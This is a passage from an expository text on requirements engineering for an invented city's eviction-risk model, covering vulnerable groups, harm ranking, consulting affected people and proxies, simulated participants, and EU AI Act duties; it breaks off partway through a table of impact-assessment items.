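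Xu and colleagues also argue that labels encourage paternalism, because officials can use them to override a person's own account of what they need. Palk and colleagues examine a real case of this, in which ethics committees sometimes allow psychiatric outpatients but not inpatients to take part in genetic research, even though the ability to consent varies widely within both groups. Some inpatients may be more stable than outpatients because they are taking their medication and have support. Committees already accept tests of whether a person can consent, but excluded inpatients never get to take one. Palk and colleagues suspect that the committees worry more about exploitation than consent. Whatever the reason, the exclusion keeps out many of the people with the most severe illness, whom the research is supposed to help.

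The arguments about overlap and change seem the strongest against lists. The argument about stigma is weaker, because a record of circumstances can also stigmatise people. A note that a tenant is "fleeing violence" is at least as sensitive as a note that they are "disabled", and more dangerous if the wrong person reads it.

### What lists are good for

A list is easy to check. An auditor can find out whether the team tested the model on disabled tenants, but would struggle to tell whether the team thought hard enough about everyone's circumstances. A team under pressure could consider circumstances briefly, find nothing troubling and stop there.

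Lists also match discrimination law, which generally protects people on named grounds such as disability, ethnic origin and religion. A city that never considers these groups could break the law without noticing, however carefully it thinks about circumstances. (The EU's AI Act draws on both approaches, since it mentions age and disability but also a person's social or economic situation.)

The third advantage is privacy. To treat each tenant according to their circumstances, the housing office would have to know who is ill, grieving or afraid of a partner. A conversation with a chatbot may reveal some of this, and Xu and colleagues rely on that. Tenants never talk to the city's model, so the office would need more data or would have to guess. The model's privacy requirements already forbid combining rent arrears with medical records.

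Xu and colleagues would keep lists of vulnerable groups. They point out that some risks leave no sign in any one conversation, such as the effect on a child of growing up with a machine that always agrees. The only warning then is knowing that the user is a child. They would use group membership to raise the starting level of protection, but not as the only trigger for it. As they put it, "groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do". Palk and colleagues similarly think that committees cannot avoid some reference to groups.

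Requirements teams can often solve the privacy problem fairly simply by considering people's circumstances during design and writing rules that protect everyone who might be in them. If no voicemail from the housing office mentions arrears, the office doesn't need to know which tenants live with someone who would use the information against them. When a rule for everyone is impractical, as with interpreters, tenants can ask for what they need, and the office can delete its record of the request once it is out of date. This approach fits two of Xu and colleagues' safeguards, inferring no more than the response requires and letting each assessment expire.

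### Power, legitimacy and urgency

In 1997, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood published what became the standard way in management research to decide whose claims come first. They call the priority managers give to a stakeholder's claims "salience", and they explain it by three attributes. Power is the ability to make an organisation do something it otherwise would not. Legitimacy is a general belief that the stakeholder's claim is proper. Urgency means the claim matters a great deal to the stakeholder and cannot wait. The more of these attributes managers see in a stakeholder, the higher the priority they give to that stakeholder's claims.

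Suppose a large private landlord supplies rent records to the invented city and wants to see the flags in return. The framework would compare the landlord with two of the city's tenants like this.

| Stakeholder | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord who wants to see the flags | Yes; can stop supplying records | Yes; tenants owe the rent | Yes; arrears grow every month | 3 |
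| Tenant with a court date | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Missed household that has not asked for help | No | Yes | No; nobody has made a claim | 1 |

The landlord comes first, although the tenant stands to lose a home and the landlord only some rent. The missed household may also lose its home, but it comes last because nobody in the housing office knows it is in trouble. Mitchell, Agle and Wood would call the tenant a "dependent" stakeholder, who needs somebody with power to take up the claim.

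The framework's ranking is meant to describe whom managers pay attention to, and it probably does that well. A head of housing who had messages from all three would very likely call the landlord first. Using the ranking to decide whose requirements should take priority is a mistake. Critics have proposed, for example, that urgency should not help decide who counts as a stakeholder and that legitimacy should mean moral legitimacy. These changes would help the missed household, but the landlord would still have more power than either tenant.

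The table still helps the team predict pressure. If the landlord threatens to withhold the records, the team should have its answer ready, and it can cite its existing ethical limit that nobody may use a flag as a reason to end a tenancy.

### Ranking by harm

Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI*, also use the word "salience", but they treat having little power as a reason for the team to seek someone out. In this proposal, which the Alan Turing Institute prepared for the Council of Europe, they tell teams to look for the people the system is likely to affect most, the most vulnerable, and those with the least influence at present.

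The proposal combines two kinds of characteristics. Protected characteristics are traits that could expose a person to abuse or discrimination, or that call for extra help. Contextual vulnerability characteristics come from a person's situation. The team considers each kind separately and then asks which groups have both. In the invented city, a disabled tenant has a protected characteristic, and a tenant whose rent is about to rise has a contextual one. A disabled tenant whose rent is about to rise has both.

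To compare harms, Leslie and colleagues adopt the definition of severity in the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights. It has three parts:

- Scale is how serious the harm is. The proposal has four levels, from "moderate or minor" to "catastrophic", which includes death and irreversible injury.
- Scope is how many people the harm reaches. The team also asks what share of each group it reaches, since a harm to a few dozen tenants could affect almost every deaf tenant in the city.
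- Remediability is whether people can get back to a situation at least as good as before. It is high for time lost correcting a record, low for economic loss or worsening health, and very low for death.

The UN principles add that an organisation that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that could not be repaired later. Eviction fits that description well, because a family that has lost its home can't easily get it back, and the children may already have changed schools by the time the mistake is found. An unnecessary call from a caseworker is less urgent, since the caseworker can still apologise for it next week.

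Severity also depends on who suffers the harm. A call from the housing office is a minor worry for most of the 700 wrongly flagged households, but it could be serious for a tenant with severe anxiety who thinks it means eviction. Leslie and colleagues therefore want affected people, or proxies for them, to help judge severity.

For an early estimate, the proposal has the team add up scores for seriousness, the number of people affected and likelihood, for a total between 2.5 and 10. In the worked example, a threat to life or to physical or psychological integrity gets 4 for seriousness, 1 for numbers and 2 for likelihood, a total of 7. Exposure to humiliation gets 3, 1 and 1, a total of 5. If the team had rated humiliation at 3 for likelihood, it would have tied with the threat to life. The total also leaves out remediability, which the team considers only in the later, fuller assessment.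 Leslie and colleagues describe this part of the work as unexplored territory and ask readers to check it closely. The invented city would do better to describe each harm in words and debate which should come first.

It makes more sense to rank claims by severity and remediability than by the claimant's lack of influence, which is better used to decide who needs help making a claim. The strength of a claim does not depend on whether it comes from a powerless tenant or a rich landlord. If the team ranked claims by lack of influence, it could put a trivial complaint from an isolated person above a serious one from a well-organised tenants' union.

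### A working table for the invented city

These ideas fit into one table. The team starts with the roles it has already found and the groups that discrimination law protects, which gives an auditor something to check. For each group, the team asks which circumstances would make the system more harmful, what the harm would be, how its members could avoid or undo it, and what say they have now. Here are three groups from the invented city.

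| Group | Circumstances that raise the risk | Possible harm | Means of escape | Present influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former partners still on a tenancy file | Left a violent partner; moved recently | A call or letter reveals where they live; perhaps irreversible | None once the information is out | None; they are no longer tenants |
| Missed families with children | No earlier contact with the office; a rent increase; plans to leave before the hearing | Loss of home and perhaps school; hard to reverse | Asking for help, if they know they can; relatives with room | None; no caseworker knows of them |
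| Disabled tenants, wrongly flagged | Someone else answers the phone; bad experiences with officials | Fear of eviction; a stranger or relative learns of the arrears; a lasting mark on the file | Getting the flag removed, if anyone tells them about it | Little; a charity sometimes speaks for them |

Former partners come first because the harm could be fatal and they have no way to escape it, even though there may be only a few of them. Missed families come second because the harm is severe and affects many more people. The disabled tenants come third, since most of the harm they could suffer is reversible, but a disclosure to an abusive relative would move that case to the top.

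The table leads the team to add a hard limit, because no requirement so far mentions former partners. The system must not show caseworkers the contact details of anyone who has left the tenancy. This takes almost nothing away from caseworkers' work, since they have no need to call these people about somebody else's rent. A ranking based on power would probably never have led to this limit.

The table shows that the capability requirement does not account for missed families. It requires at least 300 of every 1,000 flags to be right, and a supplier could meet that target every year while still missing the same kind of family. The team therefore adds a requirement to find out who is being missed, for instance by asking an advice charity how many of the families it meets after an eviction had been flagged.

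The team might also reserve 100 of the 1,000 contacts for households that come to the office themselves or through the charity. The model would then flag 900. If the 100 lowest-scoring flags are right no more often than the average of 30%, the city would lose at most about 30 correct flags by dropping them. The reserve is worthwhile if more than 30 of the 100 households that use it would otherwise have lost their home. Nobody can know that in advance, but the city could try it for a year. These families would at least have a way to get help that doesn't depend on the model.

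The existing oversight requirement lets a caseworker remove a disabled tenant's wrong flag the same day, but this helps only if the caseworker learns that the flag is wrong. The team also requires the caseworker to confirm who is on the line before mentioning rent, explain why the office is calling, and tell the tenant how to have the flag removed. Tenants can choose in advance how the office contacts them, without giving a medical reason. Every flag expires after a year because the prediction covers only that period.

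So far, though, the team has filled in the table from imagination. Some disabled tenants may fear a letter more than a call, and some families may have left before the hearing for reasons nobody in the housing office has thought of.

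## Learning what affected people need

The team in the invented city can replace its guesses by asking the people themselves, asking a proxy, or using evidence that others have already collected. Asking people directly is the best way to learn what they want and what they would refuse, but it takes up their time and can bring back bad memories. A proxy, such as a carer or an advice charity, is easier to reach and may have seen many similar cases, but can be wrong about what the person wants. Published evidence places no burden on affected people, but it usually comes from another place and another system.

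It makes sense for the team to read first, so that nobody has to explain what it could have looked up. The team can then ask affected people about whatever is still open, and use proxies only for those who can't take part even with help. A team may be tempted to skip asking people directly, especially if it believes it already knows what they would say.

### How well outsiders guess

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested this belief in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. They asked 3,249 people in the US and the UK about an AI program that would decide benefit claims faster than public servants do but wrongly reject more of them.

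In the first survey, 987 Americans, a fifth of them welfare claimants, rated 36 versions of this trade-off. The AI cut an eight-week wait by one to six weeks but made 5% to 30% more wrong rejections. Ratings ran from 0, if the participant definitely wanted a public servant to decide, to 100, if they definitely wanted the AI to. About half of the participants answered for themselves, and the rest answered as they thought someone from the other group would.

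On average, people accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrong rejections for each week saved. Claimants' ratings were 5.9 points lower than non-claimants', but the average obscures this difference because claimants were a minority of the sample. Non-claimants who tried to answer as claimants gave ratings 6.4 points too high.

The UK survey, of 1,462 people, tested whether paying people for accuracy would improve their predictions. About half received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Participants who predicted the other group's ratings earned an extra three pence for each answer within five points of that group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 4.2 points. The real gap between the groups was 5.7 points, so non-claimants seem to have noticed only about a quarter of it and otherwise assumed that claimants shared their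 views. Claimants' predictions of non-claimants' ratings were off by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they knew claimants, had claimed other benefits before or expected to claim soon.

Some of the UK participants also learned that claimants could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. (*Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the Max Planck Society's summary for the general public, reports that the right of appeal slightly increased trust in AI.) A team should therefore not assume that adding a right of appeal will make an unwelcome system acceptable.

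A later survey of 800 Americans makes the reasons for the gap less obvious. Participants chose between pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and in wrong rejections. Claimants gave accuracy slightly less weight than non-claimants did, even though claimants would suffer the wrong rejections, and they gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed and accuracy. A well-meaning official who demanded faster decisions on claimants' behalf would likewise be overestimating how much speed matters to them.

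These are modest differences in answers to hypothetical questions, and three pence is a weak incentive. Claimants did not always guess better. In the first survey they misjudged non-claimants by 4.8 points, and in the last they underestimated how much non-claimants cared about accuracy. The more reliable result is that non-claimants misjudged claimants in all three surveys, including the one in which they were paid for accurate guesses.

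This is a reason for requirements engineers to report each group's answers separately. A random survey of 500 households in the invented city would include only about 15 of the 600 that will lose their home, and their answers would hardly affect the average. The study also gives reason to be careful with proxies, since knowing claimants personally did not seem to help. But Dong and colleagues did not test carers or caseworkers, who know far more about the people they work with than an acquaintance does. They also asked only about preferences. A proxy's report of having seen tenants leave letters unopened is much more reliable than a proxy's report of what tenants would accept.

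### When somebody else has to speak

Some people can't take part in an ordinary interview. In *A Proxy-Stakeholder Approach to Requirements Engineering for Inclusive Navigation*, Wang, Madugalla and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for using proxies with one such group, people with cognitive impairments, including those with autism, ADHD, intellectual disabilities and brain injuries. People in this group often find it hard to get around on their own, and Wang and colleagues argue that many also have difficulty observing and describing their own behaviour. They add that a carer often shares the task of making a journey, by planning it and stepping in when something goes wrong. The carer then has first-hand knowledge of the task as well as second-hand knowledge of the person.

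They surveyed 80 people with experience of giving such care and interviewed another 15. The results include details that an engineer would struggle to imagine. In the survey, 91% mentioned difficulties with noise and 84% wanted maps to show quiet areas. One support worker's client would go to only one smoothie shop and would have only strawberry. Carers also said that planning starts long before the journey, a stage that earlier research on navigation had often overlooked.

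The interviews also show where a proxy's wishes can differ from those of the person they speak for. All three family caregivers wanted to follow the person's location in real time. One said this would make her confident that she could step in if necessary. The need is real, but it is the caregiver's, and the person being tracked might feel differently. Wang and colleagues recommend letting people refuse tracking and choose when to share their location, but nobody in the study could say whether those people would want tracking at all.

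Their method for working with proxies has three stages, and it would suit many other projects:

- Map the network of people around the person, and recruit both relatives and paid staff, since they see different things.
- Ask about concrete situations. "How would you help her find a toilet in a busy shopping centre?" gets a better answer than a question about navigation difficulties. Record whether the proxy is speaking for the person or giving a view of their own.
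- Label every remark with the proxy's role and compare the roles before combining them. Paid staff may talk mostly about safety and procedure, for example, while relatives talk about feelings.

The study's main weakness, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that they did not ask people with cognitive impairments directly, so they may have missed everyday frustrations and personal preferences. About six in ten survey respondents were health professionals, and only 13% were caregivers, mostly unpaid relatives. The eight participants with whom they checked their findings were also proxies. Wang and colleagues also cite research showing that people with mild to moderate impairment can answer questions about their preferences consistently, which weakens the case for leaving them out.

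Other projects have managed to include the people affected. *Walking Down the Road to Independent Mobility* (2023) describes the design of a system to train people with cognitive impairments to follow a route. The designers interviewed members of that group, as well as caregivers and rehabilitation managers. They then used prototypes, starting with paper ones, to get feedback on symbols, colours and layout. Pointing at something on a paper screen is much easier than describing a need in the abstract.

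Relying on proxies alone also seems to be unusual in research on accessible technology. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021), a review of papers from 1994 to 2019, found that 38 of 477 papers with user studies used proxies, and that 32 of those 38 also included disabled participants. Most of the papers gave no reason for using proxies, and the rest mentioned communication difficulties and the wish to spare participants the effort.

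Sparing affected people the effort can be a good reason to consult others about their needs. Edmunds, Bavan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory Design by Proxy?*, describe a graduate software engineering course whose projects involved marginalised communities. They found that the usual design workshops did not suit these communities and had students talk to expert practitioners instead. This is defensible for a course, because the exercise mainly benefits the students, but it would be harder to defend for a city about to score 20,000 households.

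In the invented city, a tenant with dementia may need a daughter's help to take part, but the team should still talk to the tenant. Caseworkers can't speak for the missed households. The advice charity can speak for families who have already moved away, though it only meets those who look for advice.

### What people said about a model that ranks them for housing

The best evidence on what affected people can contribute comes from *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023), which studied a housing model already in use in a US county. The county can house fewer than half of the people who are homeless there, and for more than two years the model had helped decide who got housing first.

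The county's previous questionnaire took a long time to fill in and asked whether applicants had exchanged sex for money or carried drugs for someone. The county worried that people would answer such questions inaccurately and that the questions would force them to relive traumatic experiences. The new model therefore uses administrative records the county already holds.

A county worker first checks that the applicant is eligible, then presses a button. The model retrieves the applicant's records and estimates how likely three events are if the person stays homeless for the next 12 months:

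- more than four visits to an emergency room
- at least one stay in hospital for mental health care, paid for by Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes
- at least one booking into jail

It turns these estimates into a score from 1 to 10, and the score determines which waiting lists the person joins. A worker can use an adapted version of the old questionnaire if the county has less than 90 days of data on someone or if the worker thinks the score is wrong. In rare cases, a worker can also request priority for someone.

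Kuo and colleagues wanted detailed criticism from people who might know nothing about AI and might find reading difficult. They drew eight short comics, one for each part of the system's life cycle: the problem it addresses, its task, its data, the definition of the model, training, testing, use and feedback. Each comic introduced a decision and left a panel blank for the participant's ideas. The researcher then shared a few anonymous answers from earlier participants, including people from other groups, so a homeless person could disagree with a county worker without meeting one. Finally, the researcher revealed what the county had done.

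The 21 participants were four county workers, five staff of non-profit services and twelve people who were or had been homeless. Many objected to the choice of events. A formerly homeless participant thought the model prioritized people who cause problems for others over those who suffer quietly. A service provider suspected it measured cost to powerful institutions more than harm to people, since hospital stays are expensive. The same provider wanted the county to judge the system by whether people kept stable housing and found satisfying work.

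Participants also doubted that the events showed who was in danger. Some people go to an emergency room to get out of the cold. Someone who stops going after weekly visits may have moved into a tent and become sicker. As one county worker put it, "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need". A formerly homeless man had gone to hospital in severe pain and left after staff searched him three times, apparently because his record suggested drugs. Another participant said hospital staff had taken her for someone seeking free opioids, which delayed her cancer treatment. For people with experiences like these, a thin medical record may be a sign of danger, but the model would tend to give them a lower score. One provider thought a 25-year-old woman newly alone on the street would get almost the lowest score, although she was in more danger than someone who had been homeless for years.

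The workers who used the model also complained that they did not know how it calculated scores. One reported that the developers' message was "don't ask what's in the sausage". The county discouraged them from using the alternative questionnaire. One worker had to fight for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only 3. Others had seen people with the highest score go into housing programmes that offered too little support, because those programmes had more places.

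Participants also disagreed. One service provider thought that a system could not be fair if it ignored race, given how much discrimination Black people face. Several homeless participants wanted it to ignore race, including an African American participant who said that "everybody has their battles". An engineer who asked only one of these groups would have got a clear but misleading answer.

Some participants rejected ranking altogether because they considered housing a right and wanted the county to provide more of it or prevent homelessness earlier. Kuo and colleagues also cite a study of child welfare by Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in which community members and social workers had major concerns about predictive models and wanted fundamentally different kinds of technological support. A team that asks only how to improve its predictions will not hear these views.

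Much of the criticism is specific enough to turn into requirements. These are possible examples for a housing model of this kind.

| Criticism | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| People who avoid hospitals have thin records | Capability: the supplier reports the model's errors separately for people with few recent records |
| Records may be years out of date | Privacy: applicants can see which records the model uses and correct them before it scores them |
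| Workers can't act on a wrong score | Oversight: a worker can change someone's priority by giving a written reason, and managers may not set a quota for such changes |
| High scorers go wherever there is space | Ethical limit: nobody may use a vacancy as a reason to place someone in a programme with too little support |

The study is limited to one county and did not compare the comics with ordinary interviews, so the results may not be due entirely to the comics. The researchers recruited homeless participants through county workers and service providers, which was a careful way to build trust. But people who avoid all services were unlikely to hear about the study, and the model lacks records for these same people. A service provider in the study warned the county that "you should be worried about who's not in the waiting room", which applies to researchers too.

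### Using existing evidence, and keeping groups apart

Some needs are so well documented that asking about them again would waste people's time. In *Human-Centred Requirements Engineering for Critical Systems*, Madugalla, Dong and colleagues (2025) designed a bushfire warning app, starting from 62 published guidelines for older people, rural residents, colour-blind people and people with little digital experience. Many of the guidelines came from earlier studies that involved these groups directly. The researchers turned them into 67 requirements. For example, icons, text or patterns must accompany any information given in colour, and essential features must work without an internet connection.

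They then tested a prototype in interviews with two older people and four rural residents. Because they could not find enough participants from all four groups, they also had eight people act out personas (descriptions of imaginary users). The two who played the colour-blind persona learned to use a simulator. The tests covered 84% of the requirements and produced positive evidence for 70%.

In the interviews, rural residents liked a link that opened Google Maps, but older participants struggled to get back to the app after using such links, a conflict the guidelines had not settled. Some participants found icons clear, while others preferred plain text. The role-players were good at spotting mistakes, such as a screen with a button to call for emergency help and a message saying people could not get it. But someone simulating colour blindness can't report what a colour-blind person has got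 used to or prefers. For that group, and for people with little digital experience, the requirements still come mainly from the earlier research.

Madugalla and colleagues handled some of the differences between users by letting them choose their own settings, such as text size, colours and page layout. This avoids having to assign an older, colour-blind farmer to a single group. It is less useful for affected people who never use the system, because they have no settings to choose.

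In *Towards Explainable Stakeholder-Aware Requirements Prioritisation in Aged-Care Digital Health*, Xiao, Grundy and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement between groups on a larger scale by surveying 103 older adults, 41 caregivers and 105 developers about health software for older people. They trained models to predict how participants would rate requirements, and used a technique called SHAP to estimate how much each characteristic, such as an illness or living alone, contributed to the predictions.

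The characteristics that influenced ratings differed a lot between groups. Older adults' ratings depended strongly on their devices and online contacts, and caregivers' ratings on the patient's health and their own earlier experience with digital health tools. Developers' ratings depended more on the software's features and data. Xiao and colleagues report that only chronic illness and living situation were influential across groups, although the older person's age also appears in the top five for all three. They conclude that no group's priorities can reliably substitute for another's.

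The method doesn't fully support that conclusion. The analysis shows which characteristics predict people's ratings, and two groups could give the same ratings even if different characteristics predict them. Developers and caregivers also described their target users or patients instead of themselves, so part of the difference may come from how well they knew those people. There were only 41 caregivers, so the researchers had to generate artificial cases to train that group's models.

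The 12 follow-up interviews are more persuasive. A developer admitted that developers overlook many difficulties because they are used to good computers and fast internet. Another interviewee said that people with old phones can't download the app. One woman cared for patients at work and for relatives at home, and wanted different things in each role. She did her best to support her patients' recovery, but when her own parents were stubborn, she let them decide. An engineer who records the source of her requirements only as "carer" loses this important difference between her roles.

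The invented city's team should therefore record who made each request and in what role, and keep each group's requests separate until it has to choose between conflicting ones. The online survey also probably attracted older people who were comfortable with technology, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. A questionnaire on the housing office's website would have the same problem.

### Running a session

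Tenants in the invented city have good reason to be careful about what they say, because the office asking for their views also decides who gets help. An outside researcher should run the sessions, and the advice charity should invite the tenants. No caseworker should attend, and the housing office should never learn who took part. Kuo and colleagues told participants that the research team was independent of the county, and let homeless participants choose to meet on campus, by video call or by phone. They met people one at a time, since participants might not speak freely in front of others.

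Consent begins with a plain explanation of what the system would do, who will see the notes and what the team can still change. The researcher should also say that taking part will not affect anyone's tenancy or place in the queue, because some people will hope it helps. Participants can skip any question or leave at any time, and at the end they should have a chance to withdraw anything they regret saying. When a relative or carer helps someone take part, the researcher still needs to check that the participant is willing.

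People should get paid for their time, as the professionals in the room do. Kuo and colleagues paid everyone $60 for sessions that averaged 108 minutes. County staff with experience of such work had recommended that amount. The team should also cover travel and childcare, and find out beforehand whether a payment could reduce someone's benefits. Anyone who stops early should receive the full amount.

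The team rarely needs participants to describe their worst experiences. The comics followed a fictional character, so participants could talk about what might happen to that character and mention their own experience only if they wanted to. In the city, the researcher could ask what a fictional tenant called Sam might do when the housing office calls about arrears. The invitation should say that the session will cover debt and eviction, and participants should have someone to talk to afterwards.

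In every session, the team should ask whether the city should build the model at all. Kuo and colleagues left the comic about the overall problem until the end, when participants understood the system, and suggest that teams at an earlier stage might start with it. If the model does not exist yet, it seems best to ask at both the start and the end. Before the first session, the team should name the person with the authority to stop the project, and that person should reply in writing to anyone who says the model should not be built. Otherwise, the team can easily record a clear refusal as "some concerns about trust".

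Finally, the team should tell participants what happened as a result of their input. A page is enough if it lists what people asked for, which requirements changed, and why the others did not. The researcher should give a date for the page at the session, and send the page through the charity so that the housing office doesn't need anyone's address.

### When participation is for show

Critics of participation say that organisations often make a decision first and then consult people to make it look legitimate. The housing study partly supports this criticism. The county held focus groups and information sessions before it launched the model, but workers and service providers remembered no follow-up. They had been able to discuss changes to the old questionnaire at least once a year, and lost that opportunity when the model replaced it. The county still held regular feedback sessions about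 its programmes, but these generally avoided anything that seemed too technical. One provider believed that the county avoided honest feedback on purpose. These are participants' perceptions, which the county may not share.

Participation can also be too narrow to matter. Kuo and colleagues note that organisations may invite people to comment on a system's screens but not on its model or purpose. A consultation about screens offers tenants nothing. Consulting people late can also limit what they are able to change. Once an organisation has paid for a system, it will probably prefer small changes to large ones, so Kuo and colleagues recommend using their method early, although they had to use it on a finished system.

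*REConnect* (2025) calls for requirements work based on trust and long-term relationships, in which communities help design a system and keep their influence after delivery. This would address the lack of follow-up that participants in the housing study complained about. But trust can make people reluctant to criticise a team they have come to like, and a friendly relationship does not give tenants the power to stop a system. Public bodies sometimes consult the people concerned seriously, as Amsterdam did with welfare recipients over a model for checking their applications. The harder question is what happens when those people reject the model.

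A team can test whether a session is worth holding by writing down beforehand which decisions are still open and who will make them. If the data, the purpose and the launch date are all fixed, the team should not ask tenants to spend two hours discussing them. It would do better to use published evidence and say that it consulted no one. If the sessions go ahead, an outsider can compare the requirements document from before and after them. If nothing changed, that suggests the sessions were for show or the team asked the wrong questions.

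Consultation can still be useful even when the organisation ignores it. After the housing study, some service providers contacted the county about problems they had noticed. A participant who had learned how the score worked decided to send in newer medical documents, and a county worker planned to explain scores to applicants more openly. These gains were small, and most came from finally telling people how the system worked.

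### Language models in place of participants

A language model can play the part of a tenant behind on rent at any hour and for almost no money, and nobody risks reliving an eviction. Some studies already use models to stand in for affected people, including *Who Sees the Risk?* and the work of Tantalaki and colleagues, but neither of these shows that the models' answers match what affected people would say.

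One reason to doubt simulated claimants is that models learn largely from what people have written, and most people who write about welfare or housing policy are probably not claimants or tenants facing eviction. The simulated answers might therefore repeat the mistake of non-claimants in the UK survey, who assumed that claimants think like everyone else. They might also be more accurate than the non-claimants' answers, since a model can draw on many first-hand accounts that the average non-claimant has never read.

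A researcher could test this by giving a model the 20 trade-offs from the UK survey, asking it to answer as a claimant, and comparing its ratings with claimants' real averages. The model would have to miss by less than the 4.2 points by which non-claimants missed. The test would need fresh answers from claimants, because the published results may be in the model's training data. It should also compare the spread of answers, since a model could get the average right while giving every simulated claimant the same opinion. That would lose disagreements such as the one about race among the homeless participants and the service provider.

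Even a model that passed would not replace the interviews. A current model could probably suggest that some people visit emergency rooms to keep warm, which would be worth checking. But it took interviews to learn that one county's workers felt discouraged from overriding scores, because nobody had written that down before the researchers asked. A simulated tenant also cannot consent to anything, or complain a year later that the city broke its promise.

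Language models are safest to use when preparing for sessions with affected people. The team can rehearse a session with a simulated tenant to find confusing questions, or ask a model to rewrite an explanation in simpler language. It should label any idea from a model as a guess and never list a simulated person as the source of a requirement.

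## The impact assessments the law asks for

The team in the invented city now has requests from tenants, caseworkers and others, and some of these requests will conflict. Before weighing them, the team needs to separate out the few matters the law has already settled. Some uses of AI are illegal, and some duties apply to every system of a certain kind. The law also requires written answers to some questions before launch, although the city decides most of what those answers say.

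Suppose the city is in the European Union, where the main law on AI is the AI Act of 2024. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed under their own name, from deployers, who use one. A city is both if it builds its own model, or if it buys an ordinary tool for forecasting rent income and turns it into a high-risk system by changing its purpose.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. Its official date is 8 July 2026, when the presidents of Parliament and the Council signed it. Other dates circulate because Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July.

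### Which social uses are high-risk

Most of the relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III of the Act lists the uses that qualify. Point 5(a), the main entry for social services, covers AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. *Recital 58*, part of the Act's preamble, includes housing assistance in this category and describes recipients as typically dependent on the help and vulnerable in relation to the authority.

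The invented city's model doesn't decide whether anyone is eligible for anything, so it is unclear whether point 5(a) applies. The European Commission's *Essential Services* collects examples that support either answer. A system is high-risk if it ranks applicants for social housing, allocates limited hours of home care among people who already qualify, or flags benefit applications for a fraud check, even when a caseworker makes the final decision. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside point 5(a), as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise people, exclude them or otherwise influence their access to the service.

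The model seems closer to the home-care example than to the preventive-care one. It does look for people who haven't asked for help, as in the preventive-care example, but the caseworkers can contact only 1,000 households, so its flags largely determine who gets help. A lawyer could still argue that a phone call is not an essential service. The city would do better to treat the model as high-risk. If that turns out to be unnecessary, the city will have lost some staff time, but wrongly treating the model as lower-risk would leave 20,000 households without protections they were entitled to.

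The Act makes an exception for narrow tasks such as translating an application or summarising medical reports that a caseworker must review anyway. The city can't rely on this exception because it never covers a system that profiles people.

### Bans and duties that come before any weighing

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It would not normally cover a list of households for caseworkers to call. It might well cover a chatbot that picked out tenants in debt and pressed them to give up their tenancies before a court hearing, even if its makers only meant to save everyone the cost of the hearing.

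The three grounds do not cover every cause of vulnerability. A tenant whose judgement suffers because a parent has just died is easy to exploit, but grief is not one of the grounds. The city can close this gap by setting its own ethical limit against pressing any tenant to leave.

Article 5 also bans some kinds of social scoring. An authority may not rate people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treat them badly, either in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. Using the housing flags to decide who gets a nursery place would fall under this ban. The team should record both bans as hard limits.

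The provider is responsible for considering vulnerable groups during development. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it can't remove, and test the system before launch against measures and thresholds set in advance. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable". The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups.

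This last duty is fairly weak, because a provider can consider the children in missed households, write a paragraph about them and change nothing. Article 9 also doesn't oblige the provider to ask affected people which risks they would accept. A draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, may make the duty more concrete. The trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people. Without waiting for the standard, the city can write into the contract which groups the provider must examine and what evidence it must hand over.

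Deployers have duties of their own under Article 26, and several of them translate almost directly into requirements:

- The city must tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system that helps to make decisions about them. On a plain reading this means all 20,000 households, since the model scores every one of them, and it would be the first that most missed households hear of the model.
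- The data the city feeds in must be relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the city controls it.
- The city must keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short here. A family that loses its home eleven months after the model passed it over would find that the evidence had gone, so the requirement should be a year plus time to complain, within the limits of data protection law.
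- If the city has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the regulator.

The Act also requires human oversight, mainly through Article 14, by people with the competence, authority and support to exercise it.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment, item by item

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess, before first using a high-risk system, how its use may affect people's fundamental rights. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. AI in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, is exempt. The amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out the assessment's six items in full.

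| Item | What the deployer must describe | In the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The processes in which it will use the system | The route from a flag to a phone call, and everyone who sees the list on the way |
| (b) | For how long and how often it will use the system | How often the model scores households, and when the city will decide whether to keep it |
| (c) | The people and groups its use is likely to affect in this context | The team's list of roles, including missed families and former partners |
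| (d) | The specific risks of harm to those people | Loss of a home for a missed family; a revealed address for a former partner |
| (e) | How it will carry out human oversight, according to the instructions for use | Which caseworkers can remove a flag, and how quickly |
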